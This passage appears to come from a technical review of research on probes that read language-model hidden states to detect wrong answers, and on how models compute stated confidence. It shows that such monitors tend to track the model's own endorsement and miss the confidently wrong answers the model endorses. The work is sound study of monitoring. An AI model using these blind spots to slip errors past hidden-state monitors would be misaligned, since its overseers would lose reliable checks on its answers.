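Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used such verdicts to build a test. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about who played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness in the sampling. To hold question difficulty fixed, Lu kept only the questions that a model got right at least once and wrong at least once, and randomly picked one right and one wrong answer to each.

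Lu then asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". An answer counted as endorsed if "Yes" had at least 0.7 of their combined probability and as rejected if it had at most 0.3. If either answer in a pair fell in between, Lu dropped the pair. This gives four kinds of answer:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
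| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

In the paper's example, a model works out 14 × 14 as 197 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86, which puts this wrong answer in cell C. Correctness and self-judgement conflict in cells B and C, so a probe that detects correctness should score B above C, and one that detects self-judgement should do the reverse.

The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, in a run that contained no judgement question. A probe on them can therefore at most detect something that is already present when the answer ends and that predicts the later verdict. It can't be detecting the word "Yes" or a reaction to being asked.

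Lu's directions are differences between average hidden states, the same recipe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used at the end of the question. With $\mu_A$ for the average state in cell A, and so on, they are

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

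The judgement direction comes from comparing answers the model endorses with answers it rejects, while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, while holding the model's verdict fixed. The two add up exactly to the mixed direction, which comes from comparing right and wrong answers in data where the model's verdict always matches correctness.

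A small example shows how this can mislead. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with correctness written along $\mathbf{u}$ at strength 1 and self-judgement along $\mathbf{v}$ at strength 2. The mixed direction is then $(\mathbf{u}+2\mathbf{v}) - (-\mathbf{u}-2\mathbf{v}) = 2\mathbf{u}+4\mathbf{v}$. An answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction:

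| Answer | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | $\mathbf{u}+2\mathbf{v}$ | 2 + 8 = +10 |
| Right but rejected | $\mathbf{u}-2\mathbf{v}$ | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Wrong but endorsed | $-\mathbf{u}+2\mathbf{v}$ | −2 + 8 = +6 |
| Wrong and rejected | $-\mathbf{u}-2\mathbf{v}$ | −2 − 8 = −10 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on answers where the model's verdict matches the answer key, but an AUROC of 0 where the two conflict, because there it scores every wrong answer above every right one.

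Training on correctness labels alone doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the model endorses 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The average right answer minus the average wrong answer is $2\mathbf{u}+3.2\mathbf{v}$. A probe along this direction still gives right-but-rejected answers a score of −4.4 and wrong-but-endorsed ones +4.4. With these strengths, wrong-but-endorsed answers score higher whenever the endorsement rate for right answers exceeds the rate for wrong answers by more than 25 percentage points.

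### What carried over between mathematics and films

Lu fitted each direction on one subject and tested it, unchanged, on the conflict cases from the other. The AUROCs below are averaged over the layers 40% to 80% of the way through the network. For the "correctness-only" column, Lu fitted a direction to the contrast between all right and all wrong answers, without using the models' verdicts. The column shows how often that direction ranked a wrong answer the model had endorsed above a right answer it had rejected.

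| Model and transfer | Correctness-only contrast ranks wrong-but-endorsed higher | Judgement direction predicts the verdict | Correctness direction predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films to maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films to maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
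| Qwen2.5-14B, maths to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films to maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B, maths to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films to maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the correctness-only contrast agreed with the model's verdict and disagreed with the answer key. The judgement direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction scored below chance every time, though the margin of error for OLMo's transfer from films to mathematics includes chance. The opinion signal was therefore the one that transferred, although many researchers treat transfer to a new subject as evidence that a probe has found truth and not some quirk of its training data.

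Lu found the same pattern on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. In these tests, Lu supplied the answer letters instead of letting the models choose. Across 16 tests, the judgement direction's AUROC ranged from 0.544 to 0.823, and the correctness direction's ranged from 0.206 to 0.487.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations of the main result. Shuffled labels and random directions produced no comparable gap between the judgement and correctness AUROCs. The gap remained in all eight transfers when Lu adjusted for the answer's log-probability and length, and when Lu computed the directions from differences between two answers to the same question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Lu also replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings, to check whether the signal was only a tendency to say yes. The gap remained positive in all 16 tests,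 but four were inconclusive because they had only 13 or 4 correct answers that the model had rejected.

### Why the correctness direction fell below chance

With no correctness information at all, the AUROCs would have been near 0.5, so the results below chance need an explanation. The worked example doesn't provide one, because its correctness direction, $2\mathbf{u}$, scores right-but-rejected answers at +2 and wrong-but-endorsed ones at −2, however strong the judgement signal is. But in Lu's data the correctness direction usually did worse than chance even on new questions from its own subject, with an AUROC of 0.219 to 0.483 in seven of eight cases.

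Average scores can reverse in this way only if the two directions overlap. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the right-but-rejected score in the example is $2-4c$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 0.5. The score along the correctness direction then includes so much of the stronger judgement signal that the model's verdict determines the ranking.

The correctness direction can still carry some information about correctness. Across all four kinds of answer, Lu found that correctness and endorsement both raised the score along the transferred correctness direction in every test, but endorsement raised it more. A probe fitted by regression might learn to subtract the overlap if its training data contain enough cases where correctness and endorsement conflict. Lu tested only differences between averages, so the result doesn't rule out a better correctness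 probe. The correctness direction worked within its own subject only for Llama on mathematics, where it scored 0.693, and it dropped to 0.222 on films.

Conflict cases make up between about 25% and 45% of the answers Lu analysed, but the sample includes only questions on which the model is inconsistent and then gives a confident verdict. The shares therefore don't estimate how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. A "Yes" may reflect an answer's familiarity, its fluency or the model's tendency to endorse text already in its context, as well as any real check. Lu didn't intervene on the network, so the study doesn't establish that the models use the judgement direction to reach their verdicts.

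An earlier experiment provides some causal evidence, though for a different direction. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, recorded Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states while it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as one that abortion should be legal. Scores along the direction in which these states varied most correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices, and at 0.995 with scores along a direction that separates true from false statements about alphabetical order. The second correlation has the same confound, since a model that gets easy statements right also agrees with the true ones.

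When Lu and colleagues steered the model by pushing its hidden states along this direction, its verdicts changed, and so did the reasoning it wrote before them. The model wrote that "i" comes before "h" when it was steered towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. The same steering had no significant effect on a choice between "apple" and "banana", so it doesn't disturb every decision. A general signal of approval can therefore change what a model accepts as true, at least when researchers amplify it.

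### Uncertainty and recall as further candidates

Correctness tends to go along with several things, including the model's judgement of its own answer and the spread of its output probabilities. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to try to separate uncertainty, as measured by that spread, from correctness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set.

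The researchers used multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four answer options, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability. They classed answers to the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and answers to the quarter with the highest entropy as uncertain. A feature met the uncertainty criterion if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and the incorrectness criterion if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty criterion, 255 met only the incorrectness criterion and 102 met both.

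Switching the features off had different effects:

- **Uncertainty only:** removing the single most important feature cut Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points.
- **Incorrectness only:** 68% of the 137 features they tested made almost no difference, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03 points.
- **Both:** removing 55 of them together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205.

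The features tied only to incorrectness, which marked confident errors specifically, were also close to useless for predicting errors. Three features tied to both incorrectness and uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from output entropy, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. So the usable information about errors was in features that also tracked uncertainty.

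The division into three groups is less firm than the suppression results suggest. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features kept that label, and most of the others met both criteria. They also measured confidence by output probability, not by the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu's result held after adjusting for log-probability, so the two studies aren't describing the same confound.

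*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject of the question. In the paper's example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and that association can produce a right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born. If the model goes through the same process in both cases, its hidden states may look much the same.

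To test this, the researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. In LLaMA, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from right answers, with these AUROCs for LLaMA:

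| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A probe that looks excellent on unassociated errors is mediocre on associated ones. Page views predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, so much of its success there may come from detecting obscure names. Associated errors occur mostly with well-known people. They made up about 29% of LLaMA's errors on the most-viewed third of the popularity range and about 1% on the least-viewed third, so a detector tested mainly on obscure people will look better than it is.

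Associated errors resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected them for depending on the name as much as right answers do. They reply that the resemblance also appears under other interventions, which corrupt the hidden states directly. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states contain something beyond recall that separates right answers from wrong ones.

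The self-judgement signal may come partly from recall, since a model might later endorse answers it strongly associates with the question. This is untested because the study didn't ask the models to judge their answers. The strength of the model's association with a particular actor could explain Lu's results, but the film's fame can't, because both answers in a pair concern the same role in the same film.

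### Catching confident errors

A monitor that reads hidden states is most useful when the model is wrong but shows no doubt. But these errors, where the model endorses its wrong answer, are the ones that a probe trained on right and wrong answers is most likely to miss.

The scores in the worked example show how easily this can go unnoticed in a test report. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 600 are right and endorsed by the model, 40 are right but rejected, 60 are wrong but endorsed, and 300 are wrong and rejected. A monitor that flags every negative score classifies 900 answers correctly and has an AUROC of 0.99. It catches all 300 wrong answers that the model rejected but none of the 60 that it endorsed.

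Raising the threshold from 0 to 8 would also catch the 60 wrong answers that the model endorses, since they score 6 and right answers that it endorses score 10. This monitor therefore has to separate right from wrong answers among those the model endorses, which Lu's conflict test doesn't measure directly. In the example, an endorsed answer scores 4 points higher if it is right, while a right answer scores 16 points higher if the model endorses it, so ordinary variation between hidden states could easily hide the smaller difference. Endorsement also made the larger difference in Lu's regressions. On the transferred correctness direction, it added 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations on average, while right answers scored between about 0.03 and 0.53 standard deviations above wrong ones when the model endorsed both.

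Probes trained on the kind of material they will monitor can do better. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge whether fixed claims were true. For each model, they took the half of the claims on which its yes-or-no output was most confident and compared how well that output and a probe separated true claims from false ones. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the models were wrong on 39% of these confident claims. On the same claims, a probe had a higher AUROC than the output for every model, by a median of 0.18 for probes using a difference of averages and 0.30 for those using logistic regression.

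Regression may have gained more by discounting part of the opinion signal, but these probes were also trained on other TruthfulQA questions and may have learned what the benchmark's false answers look like. The gains were only 0.03 and 0.06 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. On three other datasets, where confident models were right 74% to 83% of the time, most median gains were below 0.1.

### Why a hidden-state reading isn't automatically independent

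Agreement between a probe and the model's own judgment of its answer may not be independent evidence that the answer is correct. When the model answers a question about its answer, it draws on hidden states from the answer's tokens, the same states the probe reads. If those states already contain an evaluation of the answer, any mistake in that evaluation can affect both the probe's output and the model's judgment.

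*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted to a model's first answer in a conversation and then frozen while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept. The facts behind the question don't change during a conversation, so a pure truth detector's reading should not depend on which answer the model kept.

A probe on a second model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they used probes instead of the models' outputs, with the rate of "true" verdicts held equal, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs.

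Some evidence suggests that endorsement and truth are separable inside a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that one direction separated falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, and that this direction was nearly perpendicular to a direction for truth. The paper also warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood. Even when two directions are perpendicular, a probe can still mix them. In the worked example, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ were perpendicular, and the probe failed because using both helped it fit its training labels.

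Training a probe on a label other than correctness can avoid some of this problem. The probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) detects whether a computation is running on corrupted input, which stated confidence largely missed in the models and task studied. That label describes the state of the computation instead of the quality of the answer, so the model's opinion of its answer is less useful for predicting it. Developers who use an ordinary correctness probe can at least collect answers that the model endorses, grade them against an outside source, and report the probe's AUROC on those answers alone.

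## How a stated confidence is computed inside the network

A network might not use the information that a probe finds in its hidden states. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found clear examples in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Their probes could predict the model's stated confidence from the hidden states at many prompt tokens, but altering the hidden states at some of those tokens did not change the stated confidence. The researchers used five kinds of intervention to find which tokens the stated confidence depends on.

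### Computed on request or stored with the answer

A network could produce a confidence rating in two ways. It could evaluate the answer only when it has to write the rating, by drawing on the question and answer again. Kumaran and colleagues call this just-in-time computation. Or it could evaluate the answer while processing it, store the result in a hidden state and retrieve it when asked for a rating, which they call cached retrieval.

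Gemma first answered trivia questions such as "What is the name for a hare's nest?" (the answer is "form"). In a separate run, the prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer and a request to rate that answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase stands for a tenth of the probability scale, so "Highly likely" covers 0.8 to 0.9 and counts as 0.85. Each phrase begins with a different token, so the first token of the reply determines the rating. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were somewhat informative about whether an answer was correct.

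The explanation below refers to three tokens. The post-answer position is the newline right after the answer. The reporting position is the colon after the word "Confidence", the last token of the prompt, where the network produces the rating. The token right after the newline is a control.

The test works because the request for a rating comes after the newline. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the newline's hidden state is the same whether the next line asks for a rating, a translation or nothing at all. If that state determines the rating, the network must have done at least part of the evaluation before the request. If the network evaluates the answer only at the reporting position, altering the newline's state should affect the rating no more than altering its neighbour's.

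The design gives weaker evidence about whether the model automatically evaluates its answer whenever it gives one. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which makes a request to assess the answer fairly predictable. The model also read a finished answer in this run instead of writing one. This difference wouldn't matter if the preceding text were the same, because a network processes a token the same way whether it wrote or received it, but the preceding text had changed.

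### Steering the two positions

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 25 trials that the model rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 trials that it rated "No chance". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the resulting vector can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. They scaled the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to 3% of the typical length of a hidden state and added it at one token and one layer:

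$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 2 or 5, and reversing the sign of $\mathbf{v}$ gave a low-confidence version. Half of the 200 test questions had ratings near the top of the scale and half near the bottom, which left room for ratings to rise or fall.

Steering the newline changed the confidence ratings most at layers 21 to 25, while steering the reporting position changed them most at layers 30 to 35. Steering the control token had no comparable effect. Kumaran and colleagues take this order as a sign that the evaluation forms at the newline and reaches the reporting position later.

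Part of that order follows from how the network is built. A change at the newline can affect the rating only if it reaches a later token in a higher layer, so effects at the newline have to come first whatever the newline contains. The informative results are that changing the newline has an effect when changing its neighbour doesn't, and that changes at the reporting position have less effect in the layers where changes at the newline have the most, probably because confidence information hasn't reached the reporting position yet.

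Steering shows that the network responds to a vector researchers add, but not that it uses the same information in normal operation. The vector may also contain other differences between the two groups, such as how familiar the subjects were. The remaining experiments use hidden states the network produced itself, or averages of them.

### Restoring a state and removing it

Kumaran and colleagues then ran the patching test described earlier, in which they corrupted the answer and restored one original hidden state at a time. They measured the result as the share of the lost confidence that came back:

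$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. For example, if overwriting the answer had lowered a rating from 0.85 to 0.45, recovering 24.3% of the drop would raise it to about 0.55. The answer was missing from the rest of the run, so the recovered confidence must have come through the newline.

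The recovery is only partial, as expected if there are other routes. The instruction tokens between the newline and the reporting position were still processing a corrupted answer, so any contribution they normally make was lost. The experiment also used only questions with high ratings, because a low rating has little room to fall, so the result could reflect either a graded evaluation or a simpler signal that a sensible answer was present.

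For the ablation test, the researchers replaced a single hidden state with an average over 100 other trials, half with high ratings and half with low ones. An average of this kind doesn't represent medium confidence, so the question is how badly the rating degrades, not which way it moves. They counted how often the first token of the rating changed, and also used a finer measure, the score of the original rating minus the mean score of the other nine:

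$$\Delta = z_{\text{original}} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq \text{original}} z_k$$

This measure falls when the model favours its original rating less strongly, even if the rating stays the same. Ablating the newline or the reporting position disrupted the ratings, but ablating the control token did not. The newline's effects again came in earlier layers. The network therefore normally uses the newline's state, rather than only responding to signals that researchers insert there.

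### Whether the newline holds an evaluation or just the answer

These results could also arise if the newline's hidden state holds a copy of the answer, which the reporting position evaluates when the model is asked for its confidence. Restoring the copy would then bring back some confidence, and removing it would disrupt the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by swapping newline states between questions. In separate runs, they gave each question a state from a question with a high confidence rating and a state from one with a low rating. They used 400 trials with high ratings and 400 with low ones, and matched the questions and answers by length. Every swap introduces content from an unrelated question, so content alone should cause similar disruption in both runs. The key comparison is between the two swaps into the same question, one of which matches its original confidence.

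States from low-rated questions lowered high ratings, and states from high-rated questions raised low ones, by more than the matching swaps did. Swapping the control token's state had no such effect. If the newline held only an answer, and the reporting position compared it with the question in the prompt, a state from a high-rated question wouldn't raise a low rating, because the donor's answer would be wrong for a different question such as "What is the name for a hare's nest?"

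The state could still hold the donor's question and answer together, and later layers could work out the confidence from both. The steering result counts against this, because averaging over 25 different questions removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The swap experiment also had only 221 distinct low-rated trials, which the researchers sampled repeatedly to reach 400.

### Cutting the links between tokens

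The experiments so far show which hidden states matter, but not how information moves between tokens. A token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Setting a weight to zero cuts the link between the two tokens. Kumaran and colleagues cut one link at a time across 12 consecutive layers and counted how many ratings changed.

The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the reporting position, and information can pass through any of them. The researchers therefore also tested 500 questions with a very short prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 9.

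| Prompt | Link cut | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Reporting position to control token | about 10% |
| Short | Reporting position to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Reporting position to newline | about 21% |
| Short | Newline to answer | about 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to last answer token | 50% |
| Full | The same, but the newline keeps its link | 20% |
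| Full | All later tokens to every answer token | 70% |
| Full | The same, but the newline keeps its links | 40% |

In the short prompt, cutting the link from the newline to the answer had the most effect around layers 22 to 28, and cutting the link from the reporting position to the newline had the most effect around layers 30 to 36. This suggests that information flows from the answer to the newline and then to the rating. Cutting the reporting position off from the question and answer made no more difference than cutting it off from the control token, so the model doesn't seem to re-evaluate them at that position.

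Cutting the reporting position's link to the newline has a real but modest effect. It changes about 21% of ratings, while cutting an irrelevant link changes about 10%. The measure counts any change of digit, so a move from 8 to 9 counts as much as a move from 8 to 1. As Kumaran and colleagues note, finding no effect is also weaker evidence than finding one, because information may have crossed the link in layers below the cut.

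With the full prompt, cutting the direct link from the reporting position to the newline had no effect, probably because the instruction tokens had already picked up the information from the newline and could pass it on. Cutting every later token's link to the newline changed 20% of ratings, which supports this explanation.

The last two rows of the table also show that some instruction tokens normally take information directly from the answer, rather than through the newline, because 40% of ratings still changed when the newline was the only later token with access to the answer. These instruction tokens come after the request has begun, so they could be doing some evaluation on request. The attention experiments rule out a fresh evaluation at the reporting position in the layers tested, but not a partial one spread over the instructions.

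### Why the token before the answer has no effect

The activations at the newline might encode an assessment of the question alone. A model familiar with hares could rate any answer about them highly, and it could form that expectation before it starts answering. The question-only probes described earlier show that such information often exists.

Kumaran and colleagues therefore repeated their tests at the colon just before the answer, where the network has processed the whole question but none of the answer. Steering there produced no significant change in the ratings. Restoring the colon's original state after corrupting both the colon and the answer recovered no confidence, and ablating the colon caused no more disruption than ablating the control token. A probe predicted the eventual rating much less well from the colon than from the newline.

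The null result makes it unlikely that the network computes its rating before the answer and carries it forward through that colon. The question may still influence the rating, because information from the question tokens can also reach the newline directly, and evaluating how well an answer fits a question requires both.

### Beyond output probability

The newline might instead store how probable the answer was. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in stated confidence they could predict from the answer's log-probability, and how much more from the hidden states. They used $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating and 1 for perfect predictions.

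The mean log-probability of the answer tokens explained 8.4% of the variance in the ratings. Six summaries together, including the lowest log-probability in the answer and those of its first and last tokens, explained 10.0%. The researchers then added the newline's hidden state to the same regression and calculated the gain:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

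The gain was largest at layer 40, where the hidden state explained 38 percentage points of the variance in stated confidence that the other source did not. Together, the two sources explained about 48%. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.75 for separating right answers from wrong ones by the answer's log-probability. That figure measures how well output probability tracks correctness, not how much of the variance in stated confidence is explained.

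Output probability predicted correctness slightly better than the model's own rating did (0.75 against 0.71), but it accounted for little of that rating. This fits the weak link described earlier, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports similar correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline contains a richer evaluation of the answer. They consider this consistent with second-order confidence, which draws on a signal partly independent of the one that produced the answer. The regression supports the weaker claim that the rating isn't just a readout of the log-probabilities they measured. Those measurements cover only the answer the model gave, not how probability was spread over other answers. The hidden state may also predict the ratings partly by identifying the subject, as correctness probes can.

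Layer 40 is also well after the layers where steering the newline worked best. So the state from which a probe best predicts the rating differs from the state that most affects the rating.

### Side effects of the interventions

An intervention can push a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. If the output then changes, researchers may have learned only that the intervention disrupted the network. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this at layer 25 by measuring the cosine similarity between each altered state and the original. For comparison, they also measured it between states from different questions.

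The middle 90% of cosine similarities between natural states at the newline ranged from 0.998 to 1.000. Patching, ablation and steering at strength 2 kept the similarity within that range. Steering at strength 5 gave 0.992 and 0.994, which are below it, although the paper describes all three interventions as within the natural range. The measure also isn't very sensitive, because if states from unrelated questions have a cosine of 0.998, a small but abnormal change could easily go unnoticed.

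The control token provides better evidence, because the interventions altered its hidden state about as much as the newline's but did not have comparable effects on the ratings. The network might still depend on the newline for many purposes, so that any disturbance there does more damage. The swaps address that possibility because the matching and mismatching swaps both disturb the newline and differ only in the donor's confidence.

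### Other prompts and models

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100. In Qwen 2.5 7B, effects again appeared in earlier layers at the newline than at the reporting position, though steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen's ratings fell mostly into a few categories, so the researchers had to compare "Likely" with "Unlikely" rather than the two ends of the scale.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on mathematics problems and on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. On MMLU, Gemma gave mostly high ratings, and swapping a high-confidence state into a low-rated question had more effect than the reverse. They suggest that this imbalance reflects the shortage of low ratings, but it still makes the evidence for a graded signal weaker on MMLU than on trivia.

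The results were more complicated for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It rated about 92% of its trivia answers "Almost certain". When the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer, restoring the newline still recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swaps at the newline also shifted the ratings. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token, while ablating the reporting position disrupted the ratings considerably.

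In Magistral, the newline carries enough information to influence the rating, but the model doesn't need it. In the probes, information about the eventual rating built up over the reasoning and peaked at the last reasoning token, where it was about as easy to decode as at the newline, so the reporting position could presumably retrieve it from there. This doesn't contradict the null result before Gemma's answers, because written reasoning usually reaches the answer before the model states it formally. In the paper's example, the reasoning already says that a hare's nest is a "form". The evidence suggests that reasoning models evaluate their answers before they are asked for a rating, but not that they store the evaluation in a single place.

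### From the stored state to a written number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, examined the last stage of the process, in which the network turns its internal state into a number. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. To follow the rating inside the network, they took the scores of six high numbers at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the scores of six low ones:

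$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \text{high}} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \text{low}} z_c$$

They then replaced each wrong answer with the right one and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change in $L$. They used only cases in which the model had been confidently wrong and the replacement sharply lowered its confidence. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across different sets of questions. On two of those sets, removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections reduced $L$ by 74% to 79%.

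That location fits the late retrieval that Kumaran and colleagues found. But Zhao and colleagues ablated components only at the last token, so their results don't show whether an evaluation was already present after the answer.

The researchers also ran a control experiment to test what the rating depends on. In one example, Qwen had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. They replaced the answer in four ways and measured the average change in $L$ over all such cases.

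| Replacement answer | Example | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The first drop in confidence results from how they chose the cases. The other drops are informative because replacing the model's answer with another wrong one lowered confidence nearly as much as replacing it with the right one. The components they identified respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. This doesn't hold for some errors, where the right answer raised the model's confidence and the ten most important components were entirely different.

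Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, identify a different fault as a main cause of overconfidence: models often fail to base their stated confidence on their own answer. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as consistent with theirs, but their replacements had large effects, so the rating did depend on which answer was in the prompt in the cases they selected. In Gemma, cutting off all access to the answer changed 70% of ratings. This shows that the answer matters, but not that the rating distinguishes good answers from bad ones, since a prompt with no usable answer is itself abnormal. The extent of this dependence probably varies between models and questions.

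### What the stored evaluation is about

An internal state can determine a model's stated confidence without being an estimate of whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in Gemma 4 31B. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions and later decided, for each, whether to give its answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict the later decision. Both probes used hidden states from just after the answer, before the model had been shown the options for that decision.

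The probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the last token of the question, they reached 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar gap. Kumaran describes the stored state as commit-readiness, a disposition to stand behind the answer, and treats stated confidence as one partial readout of it.

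Some gap is to be expected, because the decision comes from the same network as the hidden state, while correctness also depends on facts the network may have wrong. Even a model's honest best estimate of correctness would predict its decisions better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran also found that the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This is weaker evidence of two separate signals than it sounds, because in thousands of dimensions, noise in the fitted weights tends to push any two directions towards a right angle. But the result agrees with Lu's finding that hidden states at the end of an answer followed the model's verdict more closely than the answer key.

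## Where stated confidence departs from the internal signal, and attempts to correct it

A model's stated confidence departs from its internal signal when its hidden states allow a better estimate of correctness than the number it writes. Suppose a probe $g$ turns the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability that the answer is right, and the model states the probability $s$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the size of the mismatch on new questions is

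$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(g(\mathbf{h})-y)^2\right]$$

Each term is a Brier score, the average squared distance between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the difference is positive, the probe's estimates from the hidden states predict the outcomes better than the model's stated confidence does.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a large mismatch between stated confidence and the internal signal in two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions, and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. On one set, EntityQuestions, Qwen answered 26.7% of the questions correctly. The probe had a Brier score of 0.097, against 0.455 for Qwen's stated confidence. The probe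 was also better on calibration (an ECE of 0.014 against 0.529) and discrimination (an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812).

### Poor reporting and missing information

Some of this mismatch is only a matter of scale. If a model's stated confidence ranks its answers well but runs too high, a fixed curve can correct it. Xi and colleagues fitted such a curve on trivia questions, and on new trivia questions it cut the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, about as low as the probe's 0.015. On the other three sets, where Qwen was far more overconfident, the same curve left an average ECE of 0.274. Like any rescaling, the curve also couldn't raise the AUROC, so the probe's higher AUROC on EntityQuestions reflects information missing from the stated confidence.

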